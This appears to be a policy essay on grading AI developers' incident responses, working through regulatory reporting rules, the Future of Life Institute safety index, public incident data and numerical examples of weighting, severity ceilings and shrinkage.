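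A grader has to check which duties applied to a developer on the day of each failure, because these rules don't all start at the same time. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute described the American state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, as either in force or due to take effect. A federal database of AI incidents was still only a proposal when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* covered it. One critic quoted there feared that incident reports would invite lawsuits. A supporter replied that a company that had learned from reported incidents and improved would have documents to prove it had acted responsibly.

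The European and American deadlines above only cover reports, so a developer could meet them all without repairing anything. A regulator that receives a weak analysis of the cause needs a separate power to reject it or demand more work. The US vehicle regulator used such a power when it investigated whether Tesla's Autopilot update had worked. Illinois's law requires independent audits, which might fill part of this gap if the auditors examine repairs.

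China's rules come closer to requiring the repair itself. Measures from 2023 require providers to promptly remove unlawful AI-generated content, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report the incident. But these rules mainly concern what a chatbot may say, so it is unclear whether they would cover an agent that breaks out of a test.

The official forms can also be ambiguous. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. If the developer of the painkiller chatbot added a filter on day 2 and finished retraining the model on day 60, it could justify reporting either date.

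### How the AI Safety Index treats repair

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index has two relevant indicators. One covers whether a company reports serious incidents to governments and other companies. The other, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", is new in this edition. It lists each company's publicly reported incidents and covers whether the company disclosed them and took corrective action.

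The index therefore considers repair but doesn't publish a separate score for it. The new indicator combines how bad the incidents were with how well the company responded, and it is one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain. Reviewers give each company one grade for the whole domain. The overall grade is the average of six domain grades.

If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, this one would make up 1/54 of the overall grade, or just under 2%. Raising it from the lowest mark to the highest would add only 0.08 points on the index's 4.3-point scale, while Anthropic, in first place, leads OpenAI by 0.38. But the institute lets reviewers choose their own weights, and a panel that based the entire domain on incidents could change a company's overall score by as much as 0.72. Because the institute also keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell how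 much a good repair raised a company's grade.

The evidence is also uneven. The institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. Its evidence sheet lists a survey answer about emergency procedures under Alibaba Cloud, which did not return the survey. The answer closely matches one from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, in the previous edition. This is probably a printing error, but reviewers graded the companies from these sheets.

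The institute lists related projects that grade companies' safety frameworks, safety claims or transparency. Those are worth grading, but a company can write an excellent incident plan and carry it out badly.

### What the public record says about responses

A grader without inside access might try to score repairs from news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of what such a grader would find. The study used 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article per entry. A language model extracted the responses that each article described. It found none in 2,803 entries, and a formatting problem removed nine more. The model then assigned each of the remaining 6,893 entries up to five of 32 response types.

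| Reported response | Share of classified entries, by collection |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators acted | 34–45% |
| Someone investigated the incident | 30–43% |
| Someone reported or disclosed it | 29–42% |
| Someone restricted or withdrew the system, or limited its use | 20–25% |
| Someone offered training or support | 11–17% |
| Someone paid compensation or restricted sales | 13–16% |
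| The responsible party denied or avoided the problem | 3–4% |

To check the sorting, two people labeled 300 entries without seeing the model's answers. The labels they agreed on made up 66% of all the labels either had used. By the same measure, the model's agreement with each person was higher, at 76% and 81%. So the model was about as consistent as a person, though the people often disagreed about the kind of response they were reading.

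The table describes what newspapers reported, which is a poor guide to how well developers repair failures. Many of the responses came from courts and regulators. Companies seldom publish their engineering fixes, retraining or changes to monitoring, while lawsuits and fines are public and attract reporters. Denial is probably more common than 3–4%, because reporters rarely write about a company that says nothing.

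Popchanovska and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone carried out a reported response or whether it worked. One of their cases is CNET, a news site that published AI-written articles containing errors. CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. In another case, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man killed two of his sons. The entry received a label for restricting the system, but the restriction described in the article was Apple suspending a different product. A grader relying on such data might give OpenAI credit for something Apple did.

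### Three developers, several rankings

Suppose a grader has good data on three developers whose systems get the same amount of use, and has scored their repairs from 0 to 1. Developer A had 12 moderate failures and repaired them well, scoring 0.9. Developer B had 3 moderate failures and repaired them badly, scoring 0.4. Developer C had one failure, a catastrophe that killed many people, and repaired it perfectly, scoring 1.0.

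The developers rank C, B, A by number of failures and C, A, B by repair alone. C, the developer with the catastrophe, comes first in both rankings, so it also comes first under any weighted average of the two measures.

To calculate that average, the grader has to put the count on the same scale as repair. Suppose a developer scores 1 for no failures and 0 for 20 or more. Then A scores 0.40 for its count, B 0.85 and C 0.95.

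| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count alone | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | C, B, A |
| Repair counts for 25% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.96 | C, B, A |
| Repair counts for 50% | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.98 | C, A, B |
| Repair counts for 75% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.99 | C, A, B |
| Repair alone | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | C, A, B |

A overtakes B once repair counts for more than about 47% of the grade. That threshold also depends on the scale used for the failure count. If the count score reached 0 only at 40 failures, A's 12 failures would lower its score less, and A would overtake B at about 31%. A grader could therefore give repair and count equal weight and still determine which developer gets the higher grade by choosing where the scale ends.

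Making severe failures count for more lowers C's grade, but C can still come first if repair has enough weight. Suppose the catastrophe counts as 20 moderate failures, so C's count score falls from 0.95 to 0. If repair counts for half the grade, C comes last with 0.50. But if repair counts for 90%, C comes first again with 0.90, ahead of A with 0.85 and B with about 0.45. Making the catastrophe count as 1,000 failures wouldn't change this, because C's count score is already 0.

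### A ceiling that repair cannot lift

A more reliable rule is a severity ceiling, a maximum grade for any developer whose failure caused severe harm. If the ceiling is 0.30, C can't score more than that however well it repaired the failure. A and B both score at least 0.40 at every weighting in the table, so C always comes last. The order of A and B still depends on the weights, as it should, since reasonable people can disagree about which is better.

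With a ceiling of 0.60 and repair counting for 75%, C would score 0.60 and beat B, which has 0.51. A grader who thinks that no developer with a catastrophe should outrank one with only moderate failures has to set the ceiling below the lowest score the latter could reasonably get.

With a simple ceiling, C would score 0.30 whether its repair was perfect or nearly useless, so the grade would give C no reason to stop the failure from happening again. The grader can avoid this by multiplying C's weighted score by 0.30 instead of capping it at 0.30. If repair counts for half of the weighted score, C gets 0.29 with a perfect repair and 0.17 with a repair score of 0.2. A better repair still raises the grade, but it can't make up for irreversible harm. A second catastrophe could multiply the score by 0.30 again.

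The ceiling also gives developers a strong reason to argue that a failure wasn't severe. The threshold for a severe failure should therefore depend on plain facts such as deaths, and the grader should publish it before any failure happens. The grader should also state how long the ceiling lasts. A permanent ceiling would leave a developer with little to gain from becoming safer, and one that expired after a few months would hardly matter.

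Facts can also take a long time to establish. The index describes news reports that Anthropic's Claude may have been involved in choosing the target of a strike on a school in Iran, which killed 175 to 180 people. The US military was still investigating, and Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how Claude had been used, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human made the final decision. The grader would have to establish whether Claude contributed to the deaths and, if so, whether this was a failure of the system or a use Anthropic had accepted. Applying the ceiling immediately would base Anthropic's grade on an allegation, but ignoring the case might leave the grade far too high. It would be better to publish the grade with and without the ceiling until the investigation ends.

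### Small numbers and different sizes

B's repair score of 0.4 comes from only three failures. When repair counts for half the grade, A leads B by 0.025. If the grader had marked one of B's three repairs 0.15 higher, the two would be tied. C's perfect score is even less certain, because it comes from one repair.

A standard remedy is to pull scores based on few cases toward the average. For example, the grader could add five imaginary repairs to each record, each scored at the industry average of 0.6. A's repair score would fall from 0.90 to 0.81, B's would rise from 0.40 to 0.53, and C's would fall from 1.00 to 0.67. A would now rank first on repair, because its high score is based on 12 repairs. The disadvantage is that a developer with few failures can't earn a top mark for repair, however good it is, and a weak one gets a better score than its record supports.

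How much we can infer about C's future safety from one catastrophe depends on how much developers differ in risk. Suppose half of all developers have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and the other half have a 10% chance. After C's catastrophe, there is about a 91% chance that it belongs to the more dangerous half. If the two annual chances were 4% and 6%, that probability would be 60%. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth for AI, so the ceiling is easier to defend as a judgment about the harm C has already done than as a prediction.

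The example also assumed that A and B were used equally. If A handled 600 million conversations and B only 30 million, A had 0.02 failures per million and B had 0.1. A would then be better on both measures, and no choice of weights would put B ahead. The grader should therefore divide ordinary failures by use before combining the measures.

It shouldn't do the same with the ceiling, since a catastrophe is no less harmful because the developer is large. This puts large developers at a disadvantage. With the same risk per conversation, A would be about 20 times as likely as B to have a catastrophe in a given year, provided the risk is small. That seems acceptable for a regulator concerned with total harm.

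Small developers may ask for easier standards on repair because they can't afford engineers on duty all night. The Future of Life Institute applies the same absolute standards to companies of every size. This is probably right for containment, because a user harmed by a small company's chatbot needs protection just as quickly. A grader could still give a small company more time to investigate the cause, as long as its containment stays in place.

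### One grade or a profile

Two developers that handle failures very differently can get the same overall grade. The index describes an unsecured DeepSeek database that exposed more than a million records, including users' chats. Someone locked the database within about 30 minutes of the security firm Wiz trying to contact the company, but DeepSeek never replied. If a grader gave that response 1.0 for containment and 0 for communication, the average would be 0.5. A company that scored 0.5 on both would get the same average, but its customers would need to take quite different precautions.

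Averaging is especially misleading when the honesty mark is low. A developer with perfect marks for speed, cause and recurrence but 0 for honesty would average 0.75. The first three marks probably came from the developer's own account, which the grader now has reason to doubt. The grader should withdraw those marks until somebody outside the company has checked them.

Overall grades can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. In the July index, Z.ai ranks fifth with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. Assuming all seven experts graded a given domain, Alibaba's overall score would have risen by about 0.014 if two of them had graded it one step higher there, probably enough to reverse the order. The index also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

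The argument for one grade is that people will use it. A purchasing manager may not have time to compare six scores for each of nine companies. If the grader doesn't publish a ranking, a newspaper may calculate one with worse weights. An insurer also has to reduce what it knows to a single price.

Ideally, the grader would first publish a profile with separate marks for failures per use, containment, corrective action, cause, recurrence and honesty, and a clear notice of any severity ceiling. The grader could then add an overall grade, state its weights, and report which rankings stay the same under other reasonable weights. For the three developers, the grader would report that C ranks last at any weighting under the 0.30 ceiling, and that A beats B only if repair counts for about half the grade or more. A hospital that fears errors it can't reverse might choose B, while a company planning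 to use the same system for years might prefer A.

### The data a grader would need

The grader would need certain facts about every serious failure, and about a random sample of the others.

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier, with links to similar earlier failures | Recurrence |
| The model, its version and where people used it | Knowing which systems need the repair |
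| Deaths, injuries, financial loss and number of people affected | Severity and the ceiling |
| Dates of first occurrence, first alert, containment, corrective action and disclosure | Speed |
| The claimed cause, the evidence for it and the developer's confidence | Cause |
| What the developer promised to fix, and the results of a later test | Whether the repair worked |
| Whom the developer told, and when | Honesty |

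A combined grade would also need to account for how much each developer's AI is used, how many failures are still open, how hard the developer searched for failures, and how many outsiders found first. Outside checks on a sample of the records would make it harder for developers to manipulate their answers.

Much of this would take developers little extra work, because they already have to collect it for regulators. The details that the Future of Life Institute lists from Commitment 9 cover the timeline, harm, cause and corrective action, but not the amount of use, how hard the developer searched, or a later test of the repair. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that gives each incident an identifier, so that later reports can refer to it, but its form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for the corrective action.

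Their template usefully requires the reporter to label each date as known, estimated or unknown, and a grader could do the same with its own marks. Suppose a developer scores 0.9 for speed, cause and recurrence, but nobody has been able to check its honesty. If the four marks count equally, its repair score could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.93. Publishing that range would be more accurate than filling the gap with an average, and it would give a developer confident in its record a reason to let somebody check.
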